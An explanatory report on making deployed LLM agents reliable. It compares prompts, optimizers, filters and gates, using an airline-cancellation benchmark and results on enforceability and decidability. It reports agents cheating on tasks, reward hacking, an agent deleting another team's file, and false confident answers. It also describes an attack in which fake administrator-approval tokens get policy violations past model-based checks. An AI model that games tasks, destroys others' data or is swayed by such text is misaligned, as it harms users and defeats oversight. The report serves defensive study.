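# Making deployed language models reliable: guardrails and enforced rules compared with prompts, retries and monitoring

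## What reliability means for a deployed language model

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies deploy such models to answer customers, write code and operate other software, where the same system has to do the right thing thousands of times for people who word their requests differently. Reliability is how consistently a system meets its specification across repeated runs and varied inputs. The specification states what the system must and must not do, in words or in a form a program can check. Developers try to raise reliability by rewording the model's instructions, running it again, monitoring what it does, filtering its text, restricting which tokens it can write, or checking its actions before they take effect. How strong a guarantee each method can provide depends on where it acts in the process from request to action.

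### From probabilities to actions

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the tokens so far, it computes a score $z_i$ for each token $i$ in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

In sampling, software draws one token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. The temperature $T$ controls how random the draw is. A high value makes the software pick unlikely tokens more often, and as $T$ approaches zero it picks the most probable token every time. Because each token depends on all the earlier ones, two runs on the same input can differ at a single word and then continue differently.

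Setting the temperature to zero does not remove the variation entirely. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton University study, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used zero temperature for every model that offers the setting, and repeated runs of the same task still differed. They point to hardware and server causes, such as rounding in floating-point sums and the number of other requests in the same batch.

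The input to a deployed model consists mainly of the system prompt (standing instructions that an operator places before the conversation), the conversation, and the results of any tools. The model receives these as one sequence of tokens. A rule in the system prompt therefore changes the probabilities of what comes next, as does everything else in the sequence, but nothing in the computation guarantees that the model will follow the rule.

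An agent is a language model that acts through tools. It writes a tool call, which is structured text that names a function and its arguments, for example `cancel_reservation(reservation_id="Z7GOZK")`. Ordinary software outside the model reads that text, runs the function and adds the result to the model's input. The model never accesses the database directly, so there is always a moment after it writes a call and before the software runs it.

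### An airline agent that may cancel some bookings

The same example illustrates every technique in this report. It comes from the airline part of *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a set of simulated customer-service tasks for testing agents. A second language model plays the customer. The agent has twelve tools, six of which change the data, and works on a mock database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations.

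A written policy tells the agent when it may cancel. It must first obtain the user's ID, the reservation's ID and the reason for cancelling, and before it changes anything it must list the details and get an explicit yes. If the customer has already flown any part of the trip, the agent has to transfer the case to a human. Otherwise it may cancel if at least one of these holds:

- the customer booked within the last 24 hours;
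- the airline cancelled the flight;
- the booking is in business class;
- the customer has travel insurance and it covers the reason, which means health or weather.

Under the airline's policy, an economy passenger who booked last week and has changed plans cannot cancel. But the `cancel_reservation` tool checks none of the policy's conditions, so any well-formed call goes through. The policy includes an emphatic note about this so that the agent will check the conditions itself. According to *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026), such a tool may only confirm that the reservation exists before setting its status to cancelled.

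The agent can fail here in different ways. It may write a malformed call, in which the reservation number is missing or matches no booking. The software then returns an error and leaves the database unchanged, and the agent can try again.

A forbidden cancellation is worse because it looks like success. In one task described in SASY's *Tau2 Airline Benchmark*, a demonstration page for a policy-enforcement product, the customer claims to have booked this morning, but the record shows a date 13 days ago. If the agent believes the customer and calls the cancellation tool, the tool cancels the booking and reports no error. Reddy and colleagues ran this task on two older OpenAI models, and without an outside check no configuration got it right more than once in 16 attempts. Across all 50 airline tasks, 78% of the failures they observed with the weaker model, gpt-4o-mini, were silent, meaning that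 the final database was wrong but no tool had raised an error. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) records a related case, in which an agent running with a safeguard called DynaGuard cancelled a different customer's reservation without authenticating the person asking.

An agent can tell a customer something false without making a tool call. Suppose it correctly cancels an insured booking, then writes that the refund will arrive tomorrow, when the refund policy is five to seven business days. *τ-Bench*, the benchmark from which τ²-bench descends, evaluates a conversation by comparing the final database with the state annotated as correct for the task. That comparison cannot detect the false statement about the refund, because the database is correct.

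### Reliability, capability and safety

Capability is what a system can do at all. An agent that handles a difficult cancellation correctly in one run out of five has shown the capability, but an airline would not want to use it. A less capable system can still be very dependable within a narrow range of tasks. The difference between capability and reliability matters more when nobody reviews the output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest, which may be useful as an assistant to a person who reviews its work but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

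Safety concerns harm, and an agent can be safe without being reliable, or the reverse. An agent that refuses every cancellation never makes a forbidden one, but it fails every customer who qualifies. An agent that follows a badly written policy exactly is reliable, but it can cause harm repeatedly. The Princeton researchers use "safety" more narrowly, to mean how often an agent breaks a constraint and how severe the consequences are. Their study excludes deliberate attacks and the system's broader values.

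Besides that narrow kind of safety, they measure three other parts of reliability: consistency (whether the same task ends the same way on every run), robustness (whether performance survives a reworded request or a failed tool) and predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results). Predictability would be useful to the airline because an agent that could recognize its own doubtful cases could pass those to a person and handle the rest.

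### Counting successes in a row

The usual benchmark score is the average success rate, and it conceals a great deal. *τ-Bench* introduced a stricter measure, pass^k: the probability that $k$ independent attempts at a task all succeed, averaged over tasks. If task $t$ succeeds with probability $p_t$ and there are $N$ tasks,

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} p_t^{\,k}$$

When $k=1$, pass^k is the ordinary average success rate. The similarly named pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, so it measures capability. As $k$ grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

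An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a probability of $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$ of succeeding eight times in a row, so its pass^8 is 43%. A second agent, which always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the other half, also averages 90%, but its pass^8 is $(1 + 0.8^8)/2 \approx 0.58$, or 58%. A third agent, which always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest, has the same average and a pass^8 of 90%. The third agent is by far the easiest to deploy because its operator can identify the tasks it always fails and route them to a human.

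Since $p_t$ is unknown, testers run each task $n$ times, count the successes $c$, and compute the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes, $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. Four successes in five runs give a pass^2 of 6/10 for that task.

Reddy and colleagues report such figures for gpt-4o-mini on the airline tasks. Success falls from 29.6% at $k=1$ to 16.8% at $k=2$ and 8.0% at $k=5$, so the agent got only four of the 50 tasks right on all five runs. If every task were equally hard, the success rate at $k=5$ would be about 0.2%. The agent can therefore be trusted with a few tasks, but on many more the outcome changes from run to run, and a real customer gets only one run.

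Pass^k repeats the same task, so it doesn't measure how well an agent handles variation in the input. Real customers ask for the same thing in different words, and an agent that scores well on repeated runs can still do badly when the request is reworded.

### How reliable current models are

Rabanser and colleagues measured both kinds of variation. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on τ-bench's customer-service tasks and on GAIA, a set of 165 assistant tasks that require web browsing and working with files. They ran each task five times under identical conditions. They also tried five paraphrases of every instruction, made tools fail with probability 0.2, and changed the format of tool interfaces and data. Because earlier work had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks, they used only the other 26.

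Over those 24 months, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Most models handled broken tools well, but many did worse when an instruction was rephrased. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of attempting a task. The newest models broke rules much less often, though incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench.

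In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy across the 15 agents ranges from 17% to 80%, while the overall reliability score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The comparison needs some care because the two scales differ. The reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and most agents score close to the maximum on robustness, which narrows the range.

The consistency component also scores consistent failure as highly as consistent success. For a task with observed success rate $\hat{p}$ it equals $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$, which is 0.64 for an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and 1 for an agent that always fails. This is how the least accurate agent on the tracker, at 17%, reaches an outcome consistency of 0.80, above the 0.71 of an agent with 71% accuracy. Consistent failure doesn't count as reliability as defined at the start, which is doing consistently what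 the specification requires, and it doesn't raise pass^k either. The Princeton finding is still evidence that steadiness has not improved as fast as average performance. It covers models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which now have successors.

Those successors differ widely, and the differences depend on the type of failure. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) runs AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that scores correct answers separately from how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second on correct answers, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), but at maximum effort it guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. In the firm's other tests from autumn 2026, the rate was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini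 4 Argon. When an airline's chatbot guesses this way, it gives customers false information about baggage or refunds.

Models rank in a different order on cheating. The security startup Gray Swan launched *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the highest rate, 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and gives the example of an agent that was told to free space in a shared cache and deleted a 9,100 MB file another team was still using. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found rates from 0% to 13.9% among 13 models on a different set of tasks.

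So the model that cheats least in Gray Swan's 25 scenarios also guesses often. Some users would dispute that it cheats least. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) finds the same model brilliant at very hard problems, poor at working out what the user wanted, and prone to chasing whatever an automatic grader would like. An airline choosing a model would have to decide which failure would do it the most harm, then test for that failure on its own tasks. This would give it a measured failure rate, not a guarantee, and the rate might not hold under other conditions.

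### Where a developer can intervene

An operator can affect the outcome of a cancellation request at several points. The earliest is the input, where the operator can rewrite the policy in the system prompt or add worked examples. The operator can also run the model several times on the same request and take the majority answer, or ask it to review its own decision. During generation, software can block every token that would break the required format. This prevents a call with no reservation number, but it doesn't check whether the customer qualifies.

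A filter can check the completed text for a wrong statement about refunds before the customer reads it. A gate, which is a check outside the model on a proposed action, can compare a tool call with the booking record before the tool runs. With a handful of gates, Reddy and colleagues raised gpt-4o-mini's success rate on the airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%. Monitoring the record of what happened can reveal that a cancellation broke the policy, but only after the booking has been cancelled and the refund started.

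## What counts as a guarantee, and what can be guaranteed

Suppose an airline asks its supplier how often the agent will make a forbidden cancellation. The supplier could answer that it saw none in 3,000 tests, that the rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, or that a forbidden cancellation cannot happen. All three answers might be true of the same system, but each needs different evidence.

Measured reliability is the count of failures in tests, which does not guarantee the same result under other conditions. A statistical guarantee gives an upper limit on the failure rate at a stated confidence level, provided that the tests resemble the cases the claim covers. A proved guarantee holds in every case its assumptions cover, however rare, whichever model the operator uses. Suppliers often blur these claims. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, argue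 that anyone offering an assurance should distinguish proved properties from measured reliability and state the assumptions behind each.

### How much a series of clean tests supports

Anyone can work out by hand the statistical bound for a series of tests without a failure. Let $p$ be the true failure rate. The probability that $n$ independent tests all pass is $(1-p)^n$, which shrinks as $p$ grows. The bound at 95% confidence is the rate at which a clean series would occur only 5% of the time:

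$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 \approx 2.996$, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. The supplier can claim a failure rate below 0.1% after 3,000 tests without a failure, but only below 6% after 50. A single failure among the 3,000 raises the bound to about 0.16%.

The rule assumes that the tests are independent and drawn from the same conditions as real use. Running the 50 airline tasks 60 times each also gives 3,000 tests, but passing them all would support a claim only about those 50 tasks. The count also restarts when the operator changes the model or the system prompt. Even at a failure rate just under 0.1%, an airline that receives 10,000 such requests a day could make about ten forbidden cancellations daily.

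In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) derives a comparable bound for a filter whose threshold the developer has calibrated on labelled violations. This bound also holds only while the violations in real use resemble the labelled ones.

### Rules that a mechanism can enforce by stopping a program

A proof needs a precise rule, and the form of the rule determines which mechanisms can enforce it. Computer scientists distinguish two basic forms. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, for example that the agent never cancels a trip the customer has partly flown. A run breaks such a rule at a definite step, and nothing later can undo the breach. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that every customer who qualifies eventually gets the cancellation. No finite record can show that a run has broken this rule, because the cancellation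 might still come at the next step.

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that a mechanism can enforce only safety properties if it monitors a program step by step and can only intervene by stopping it. Such a mechanism has access to a single run, so it must evaluate each run on its own. It can't allow a run that has broken the rule so far on the assumption that later steps will fix it, because the program might end first. If it rejects a run, it must do so after a finite number of steps. Every rule that meets these conditions is a safety property.

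This excludes some rules that an airline might well want, such as "the outcome must not depend on the customer's name." Checking that rule means comparing a run with what would have happened under a different name, which the record of a single run does not show. Liveness rules, which require that something eventually happens, are unenforceable for a different reason. In Schneider's example, a mechanism can forbid a seller who has taken payment to do anything except deliver the service, but the seller can still do nothing and keep the money. A gate likewise cannot make an agent carry out a permitted cancellation, though it can block a forbidden one.

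Some safety properties cannot be enforced either. "No refund takes longer than seven business days" is a safety property, because the breach is definite once the seventh day ends without a refund. But no mechanism can stop time from passing. Schneider raises this problem for a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, accounts for it in the theory by separating the actions a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe.

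Ray proves that edit automata, which can also hold back and insert actions, enforce strictly more rules than gates that must decide on each action at once. Ray's example is the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. An edit automaton holds each payment until the program issues the confirmation and then releases the two together, so an unconfirmed payment never goes out. A gate can't do this, because it can't take back a payment it has allowed, and if it blocks the payment, it also blocks those that a confirmation would have followed.

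For the airline, the corresponding rule is that a refund must follow every cancellation. Holding back the cancellation until the agent requests the refund would be awkward, since an agent normally waits for the result of one tool call before making the next. Insertion is easier because the booking software can start the refund itself whenever a cancellation goes through.

Software can also change the information a program receives. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) considers a file whose existence must stay secret from untrusted programs. No monitor can determine whether a program behaves exactly as it would if the file did not exist. But software that rewrites the program before it runs can give it a directory listing that omits the file, so there is no need to check. An airline can use the same method by removing other customers'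 bookings from everything the lookup tool returns.

### When an exact filter exists

A filter judges a text rather than a sequence of actions. A check is sound if it blocks everything forbidden, permissive if it passes everything permitted, and exact if it does both. Soundness and permissiveness are each trivial to achieve alone, since a filter that blocks every message is sound and one that passes every message is permissive. According to Amer and colleagues, whether a filter can be exact depends on whether the policy is decidable, which means that some algorithm always finishes and correctly determines whether a given text breaks the policy.

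Their theorem has these premises:

- The model can emit every finite string, given some prompt and some outcome of its random choices.
- The policy is a fixed set of forbidden strings, so whether a text breaks it does not depend on who reads it or when.
- The filter is an algorithm that receives the prompt and the output and always finishes with a verdict. It may itself be a language model.

Under these premises, an exact filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

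For the proof, first suppose the policy is decidable. Then the algorithm that decides it is an exact filter. For the other direction, suppose someone has an exact filter and wants to know whether a string $w$ is forbidden. They run the model on each combination of prompt and random choices, in a fixed order, until it produces $w$. The search may take very long, but it ends because the model can emit every string. They then give the filter $w$ and the prompt that produced it. Since $w$ is a possible output for that prompt and the filter is exact, the verdict is correct. The search and the filter together therefore decide the policy, so an undecidable policy has no exact filter.

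If a policy is undecidable, every filter for it is wrong about infinitely many strings, because a filter with only finitely many errors could be turned into an algorithm that decides the policy by adding a list of corrections. Every sound filter therefore blocks infinitely many permitted strings. Even a randomized filter is wrong at least half the time on some output.

### Which policies are decidable

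The theorem moves the question from the filter to the policy, and policies differ greatly.

| What the policy forbids | What the check examines | Can the check be exact? |
|---|---|---|
| Any phrase on a fixed list | The text | Yes, in one pass through it |
| False statements about addition and multiplication of whole numbers | The text | No |
| Programs that ever perform a harmful action | The program's code, before it runs | No |
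| The same, if every program halts within a number of steps computable from its code | The program's code, with a trial run | Yes |
| A named harmful action | Each action, just before it happens | Yes, if the check sees and can stop every action |

The result for arithmetic follows from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which implies that no algorithm can list all the true statements of arithmetic without also listing some false ones. The result depends on arithmetic including both addition and multiplication, because an algorithm can decide whether any statement about addition alone is true.

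Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine, for every computation, whether it will ever finish. This limits what a filter can guarantee about a program's behaviour. Suppose a filter had to decide from a program's code whether the program will ever delete a certain file. Any computation can be put into a program that runs it without touching the file and then deletes the file. The program deletes the file if and only if the computation finishes, so a filter that was always right could determine whether any computation finishes, which Turing proved impossible. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is true.

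Hamlen and colleagues had already proved the general result for programs, that checks completed before a program runs can enforce exactly the decidable policies. A check that acts while the program runs can do more because it doesn't have to predict what the program will do. It can wait until the program is about to delete the file and stop it then. Amer and colleagues prove that such a check is exact if the policy names the harmful actions and the check observes every action and can stop each one. They call this check a monitor, but it is a gate because it stops actions before they take effect.

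The advantage disappears when an action is harmful because of the text it delivers. A gate can stop the agent from sending a message, but it first has to classify the message as harmful or safe, so it has the same limit as a filter.

The airline agent needs checks of both types. A gate on `cancel_reservation` can compare the booking time with the clock, read the cabin class and look up whether any flight has departed. The policy on those fields is decidable, so an exact gate can exist. The false promise that a refund will arrive tomorrow is delivered text, so it needs the other type of check.

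A policy on refund messages can still be decidable. For example, it is easy to check the rule "A message containing the word *refund* must be one of ten approved texts." The rule "Tell the customer nothing misleading" does not yet define a set of forbidden strings, because nobody has specified which statements mislead which customers. The theorem applies only after someone has done so, and for most rules about free text the lack of a definition is the first obstacle.

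### Testing the premises

Deployed models do not satisfy the first premise, because operators limit the length of their outputs. The number of possible outputs is then finite, and every finite set is decidable. As Amer and colleagues point out, an exact filter could in principle be a table with a verdict for each output. In practice, nobody could build the table by listing outputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens, it would need up to $10^{5000}$ entries. If the policy is undecidable, no single algorithm produces the right table for every length limit. A particular policy may still have a simple exact filter at a particular limit, but the theorem does not show whether it does.

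A time limit on programs makes their behaviour decidable in the same way. If the system stops every program after $T$ steps, a checker can run the program in isolation for $T$ steps and observe what it does. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right cannot be much faster than this in the worst case, because someone can write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. Any verdict on such a program that arrives well before the limit is wrong. In a test of eight checkers against programs written to defeat them, only the checker that ran each program for the full time was right, and every faster one was wrong at every time limit tested.

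A filter can err on infinitely many strings and still err rarely, because those strings may be ones that no model is likely to write. Amer and colleagues show that for any policy and any fixed distribution of outputs, there is a sound filter that blocks permitted outputs as rarely as one likes. It passes the permitted members of a large finite set that covers nearly all of the traffic, and it blocks everything else. They prove only that the filter exists. To build it, someone would still have to find out which members of the set are permitted.

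Pérez-Acle's experiments on 2.2 million random programs also suggest that hard cases are rare in ordinary use. Of the programs whose behaviour the study could determine, 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs tested, watching for 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, but watching for 128 steps missed none at any program length. Agents do not write random programs, so these percentages do not apply to deployed systems.

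A check's average performance is a poor guide when an adversary seeks out the inputs on which it fails. Let $\alpha$ be the share of uses that come from an attacker, $\sigma$ the attacker's success rate and $\lambda$ the smallest loss from a success. Amer and colleagues note that the expected loss per use is then at least $\alpha\sigma\lambda$, however well the check performs on ordinary traffic. If one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds half the time, and each success costs the airline $1,000, the airline loses at least $50,000 per million requests.

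Ray tested an attack on checks that rely on a model's judgment. Adding 16 tokens that claimed an administrator's approval, without changing the violation itself, raised the share of violations missed by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 models. Ray also calculates how such an attack weakens a statistical guarantee. If calibration on ordinary violations keeps the probability of an unsafe session below $\delta$, and an attacker can raise the miss rate by at most $\eta$ at each step, the bound rises to $\delta + H\eta$ over $H$ steps. With ten steps and an $\eta$ of 0.2, the bound exceeds 1 and no longer guarantees anything.

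An exact gate does not have this weakness, because its guarantee covers the worst case. No wording of the customer's request can change the booking date in the database.

The operator can also make the task easier by limiting what the agent may submit. Pérez-Acle points out that a gatekeeper only needs a checkable list that contains everything it must allow and nothing forbidden, so it does not have to classify every possible program. An airline, for example, must allow qualifying cancellations but need not run arbitrary code. It can avoid most of the undecidable questions by giving the agent twelve tools with fixed arguments and no way to run its own code.

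### A broader claim about guardrails

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a proof with a broader conclusion in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026. NIST presented it as showing that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The argument, which Vassilev first set out in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), adapts the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's theorem.

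A proof checker can't verify every true statement about forbidden prompts. One example is the statement "every program that outputs $x$ is longer than $n$ bits", where $x$ is a forbidden prompt and $n$ is a number. Only finitely many programs have $n$ bits or fewer, and there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, so the statement is true for some $x$. Suppose a program goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some $x$, and then outputs that $x$. The program needs about $\log_2 n$ bits to store $n$, plus a fixed amount of code, so for large $n$ it is shorter than $n$ bits. If it finished, it would output a prompt that no program that short can output. So it never finishes, which means the checker never accepts a proof of the statement for any $x$.

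This does limit what a checker can prove, but the conclusion about guardrails does not follow. The truth that the checker cannot verify is about the length of the programs that output $x$, and a filter can identify $x$ as forbidden and block it without determining that length. The proof also searches through the forbidden prompts up to each length, which assumes that a program can pick them out. Such a program would itself be an exact filter, which contradicts the proof's conclusion. A filter that blocks every prompt is a simple counterexample, because it is finite and no adversarial prompt gets past it. That filter would be useless, so a valid impossibility result has to require that the filter also pass what is permitted, as the theorem of Amer and colleagues does.

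Vassilev gives a second version for real models, which accept only prompts of limited length. In one branch of that proof, the statement about program length is false for every forbidden prompt. Vassilev treats the checker's failure to verify a false statement as confirming the theorem, but the theorem requires a true statement that the checker cannot verify.

NIST concludes from the proof that organizations should employ red teams, who look for successful attacks before real attackers do, and keep updating their guardrails against the attacks they find. It also advises them to limit the damage from a successful attack and recover from it quickly. This is good advice, but the support for it comes from experience with attacks rather than from the proof. Vassilev describes attackers who hide requests in poetry, role play or pictures made of text characters, or who escalate a conversation gradually.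 This experience gives the airline reason to expect that some customers will get past any filter that interprets free text, and to enforce the cancellation policy where wording has no effect.

### What every enforcement guarantee assumes

A proof about a gate describes a mathematical model of the system, so the guarantee holds only as far as that model matches the real system. Schneider lists some of the conditions: the mechanism must be able to stop the program, it must receive every relevant step, and the program must not be able to tamper with it. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a formal account of when people can justifiably rely on an AI system, applies similar conditions to AI safeguards. A safeguard can suppress only events that the system controls and can decide only from what it observes. The airline's guarantee therefore depends on a correct rule, true facts and no way around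 the check.

A gate enforces the rule that programmers wrote, so if they leave out the condition about flights already flown, the gate will allow those flights to be cancelled every time.

Some of the facts that the policy depends on are hard to verify. The booking date and cabin class are in the airline's own database, but the insurance condition depends on why the customer is cancelling, and the agent usually has only the customer's word for that. A gate can confirm that the customer has insurance and that the stated reason is illness, but not that the customer is ill. It can therefore guarantee only that no booking is cancelled under the insurance condition unless an insured customer has given a covered reason, which is less than the policy requires. Hamlen and colleagues distinguish this kind of failure, in which the mechanism cannot observe the relevant fact, from a lack of computing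 power. A better algorithm might help when computing power is the limit, but it would not let the gate observe whether the customer is ill.

Ray's theorem on gates has the same dependence. It guarantees that a rule is enforced given yes-or-no facts that something else supplies. A daily limit on transfers needs only amounts, recipients and a trusted clock, but a ban on emailing personal data to outsiders needs a judgment about what counts as personal data. If a language model makes that judgment, the guarantee is only as reliable as the model.

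Routes around a check can be hard to find. Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The rule works only if its definition of sending covers every way of sending a message, including ones buried deep in the system. Similarly, the airline's gate has to cover every tool or interface through which the agent could cancel a booking, not just `cancel_reservation`.

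A forbidden action can also get through because the check itself fails. Reddy and colleagues built their gates to fail open, which means that if a gate's code crashes, the system records the error and lets the tool call through. They did this so that a bug in a gate would not block legitimate requests. But a forbidden cancellation would go through if the booking had a missing date or any other data that crashed the check. Blocking the call after an error would prevent this, but customers who qualify would then be turned away whenever such a bug occurred.

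## Asking the model through its prompt

The simplest way to get an agent to follow the cancellation policy is to write the policy into its system prompt. The standard agent in τ²-bench has no other safeguard. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) tested this arrangement with Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The agent completed 39% of the airline tasks and made a wrong change to the database in 54% of its conversations. Different wording might have worked better, and there are several ways to look for it.

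### Writing, searching and tuning

In prompt writing, also called prompt engineering, a person drafts instructions, tries them on some requests and revises them. Many people add worked examples, such as a conversation in which the agent correctly refuses to cancel. In automatic prompt optimization, a program generates many versions of the instructions, scores them on example tasks and keeps the best. Both produce ordinary text that a person can read and edit.

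Prompt tuning, in its technical sense, produces numbers instead of text. A model converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, before processing it. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) put extra vectors in front of those for the input and trained only the extra ones on labelled examples, leaving the model unchanged. These trained vectors, called soft prompts, need not correspond to any words. With models of billions of parameters, they worked about as well as retraining the whole model. The survey *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023) reports that a model with 11 billion parameters did equally well with 5 vectors and with 150.

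But training the vectors requires access to the model's internals. Another survey, *Efficient Prompting Methods for Large Language Models* (2024), explains that research on soft prompts slowed because many large models are closed. An airline that rents such a model over the internet normally has to use text prompts.

### What a prompt can change

A prompt affects the scores $z_i$ from which the software computes the probability of each token. Since $e^{z_i/T}$ is positive for any finite score, no wording can bring a token's probability to zero. Suppose that only two continuations matter when the agent has to decide, one that begins a forbidden cancellation call and one that begins a refusal. If the refusal's score is higher by $d$, then at temperature 1 the probability of the forbidden call is

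$$\frac{1}{1+e^{d}}$$

With $d=7$, that is about nine forbidden calls in 10,000 requests. A better prompt that raises $d$ to 10 reduces the rate to about one in 22,000. A real agent writes many tokens before the call and can go wrong at any of them, so its failure rate is harder to calculate, but the same limit applies at every token.

Many operators use sampling settings that discard the least likely tokens, whether or not the policy forbids them. If a customer's story has made the forbidden call the most likely continuation, these settings won't remove it.

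At temperature zero, the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so the forbidden call would never happen for the input in this example, apart from the small hardware effects described earlier. But the next customer writes a different message, which changes the scores, and the refusal may no longer score higher than the call. Temperature zero makes the answer to a given input repeatable, but not necessarily correct.

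In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, removing the randomness from a model's sampling did not change its error rate. Their agent carries out the steps of a project, such as buying equipment, when the user asks for them, and it must not repeat a finished step unless the user orders a redo. They collected 248 moments at which the user mentioned a finished step again under a new order number. With random sampling, Qwen3-235B wrongly repeated the step in 21% of its replies. When the software always chose the most probable token, the model repeated the step at 52 of the 248 moments, also 21%.

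### Searching for better instructions

GEPA, a widely used prompt optimizer, comes from Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*. The name stands for Genetic-Pareto. The operator supplies a starting prompt, a set of example tasks, a function that scores each attempt and comments on it, and a limit on the number of runs. The program sets some of the examples aside for comparing prompts, then repeats four steps:

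1. It picks a prompt from its pool of candidates, which at first contains only the starting prompt.
2. It runs the agent with that prompt on a few examples and records the agent's text, its tool calls, the score and the comments, such as "cancelled a booking made 13 days ago".
3. A language model reads the prompt and this record, looks for instructions that could explain the failures, and writes a revised prompt.
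4. The program tries the revised prompt on the same few examples. If the score improves, the new prompt joins the pool and the program scores it on all the examples set aside.

When the runs are used up, the program returns the prompt with the best average on the examples set aside.

If step 1 always chooses the prompt with the best average score, the program tends to get stuck on small variations of that prompt. GEPA instead keeps every prompt that has the top score on at least one example, unless another prompt scores at least as well on every example and better on at least one. It then picks at random from the remaining prompts, favouring those with the top score on more examples. For the airline, a prompt that handles insurance claims unusually well would remain available for revision even if its average was mediocre. On four tasks with the small model Qwen3 8B, choosing prompts this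 way gained 12.4 points on average, compared with 6.1 for always revising the prompt with the best average.

Across six tasks, GEPA raised the average score from 45.2 to 54.9 with Qwen3 8B and from 53.0 to 65.2 with GPT-4.1 Mini. Qwen3 8B improved by 20 points on questions that require several documents, but by only 1.7 points on IFBench, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions and is closer to what the airline needs.

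The search took between 1,839 and 7,051 runs per task, mostly to compare candidates. Retraining the model by reinforcement learning took 24,000 runs per task and gained less on average. Each airline run is a whole conversation, so there would be several times as many model calls as runs.

Improvements were smaller in two papers from 2026. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on new mathematics problems from 85.2% to 90.8%. Some of the gain came from instructions about the answer format that the scoring program expected. The result comes from a single optimization run, so another run might differ. *Reinforced Agent* applied GEPA to a hand-written prompt for a model that reviews tool calls. Accuracy rose by 1.5 points on one part of the test and 2.8 on the other, while the prompt grew from 358 tokens to 1,599.

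An airline would also have to choose the scoring function carefully. GEPA returns the prompt with the best average score, which may be one that serves many customers slightly better but makes forbidden cancellations slightly more common. The airline can prevent this only by penalizing forbidden cancellations heavily and including enough examples in which they might occur.

### Inputs unlike the examples

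An optimizer can fit a prompt too closely to the examples it uses. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) observe in *TextReg* that optimized prompts often grow longer and collect rules that apply to only a few cases. In a counting task, "list each item before giving the total" helps with every input, but "count tomatoes as vegetables" helps only when there are tomatoes. The second rule may raise the score on the examples, but it takes up space in the prompt for every other input.

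For the airline, a narrow rule would be "if the customer says they booked this morning, check the date." A broad one would be "take every fact about a booking from its record, never from the customer." Only the broad rule covers a customer who lies about the cabin class. Fu and colleagues built a prompt optimizer that discards feedback tied to single cases and shortens prompts that grow too much. It improved accuracy on inputs unlike the examples by up to 11.8% over TextGrad, an earlier optimizer.

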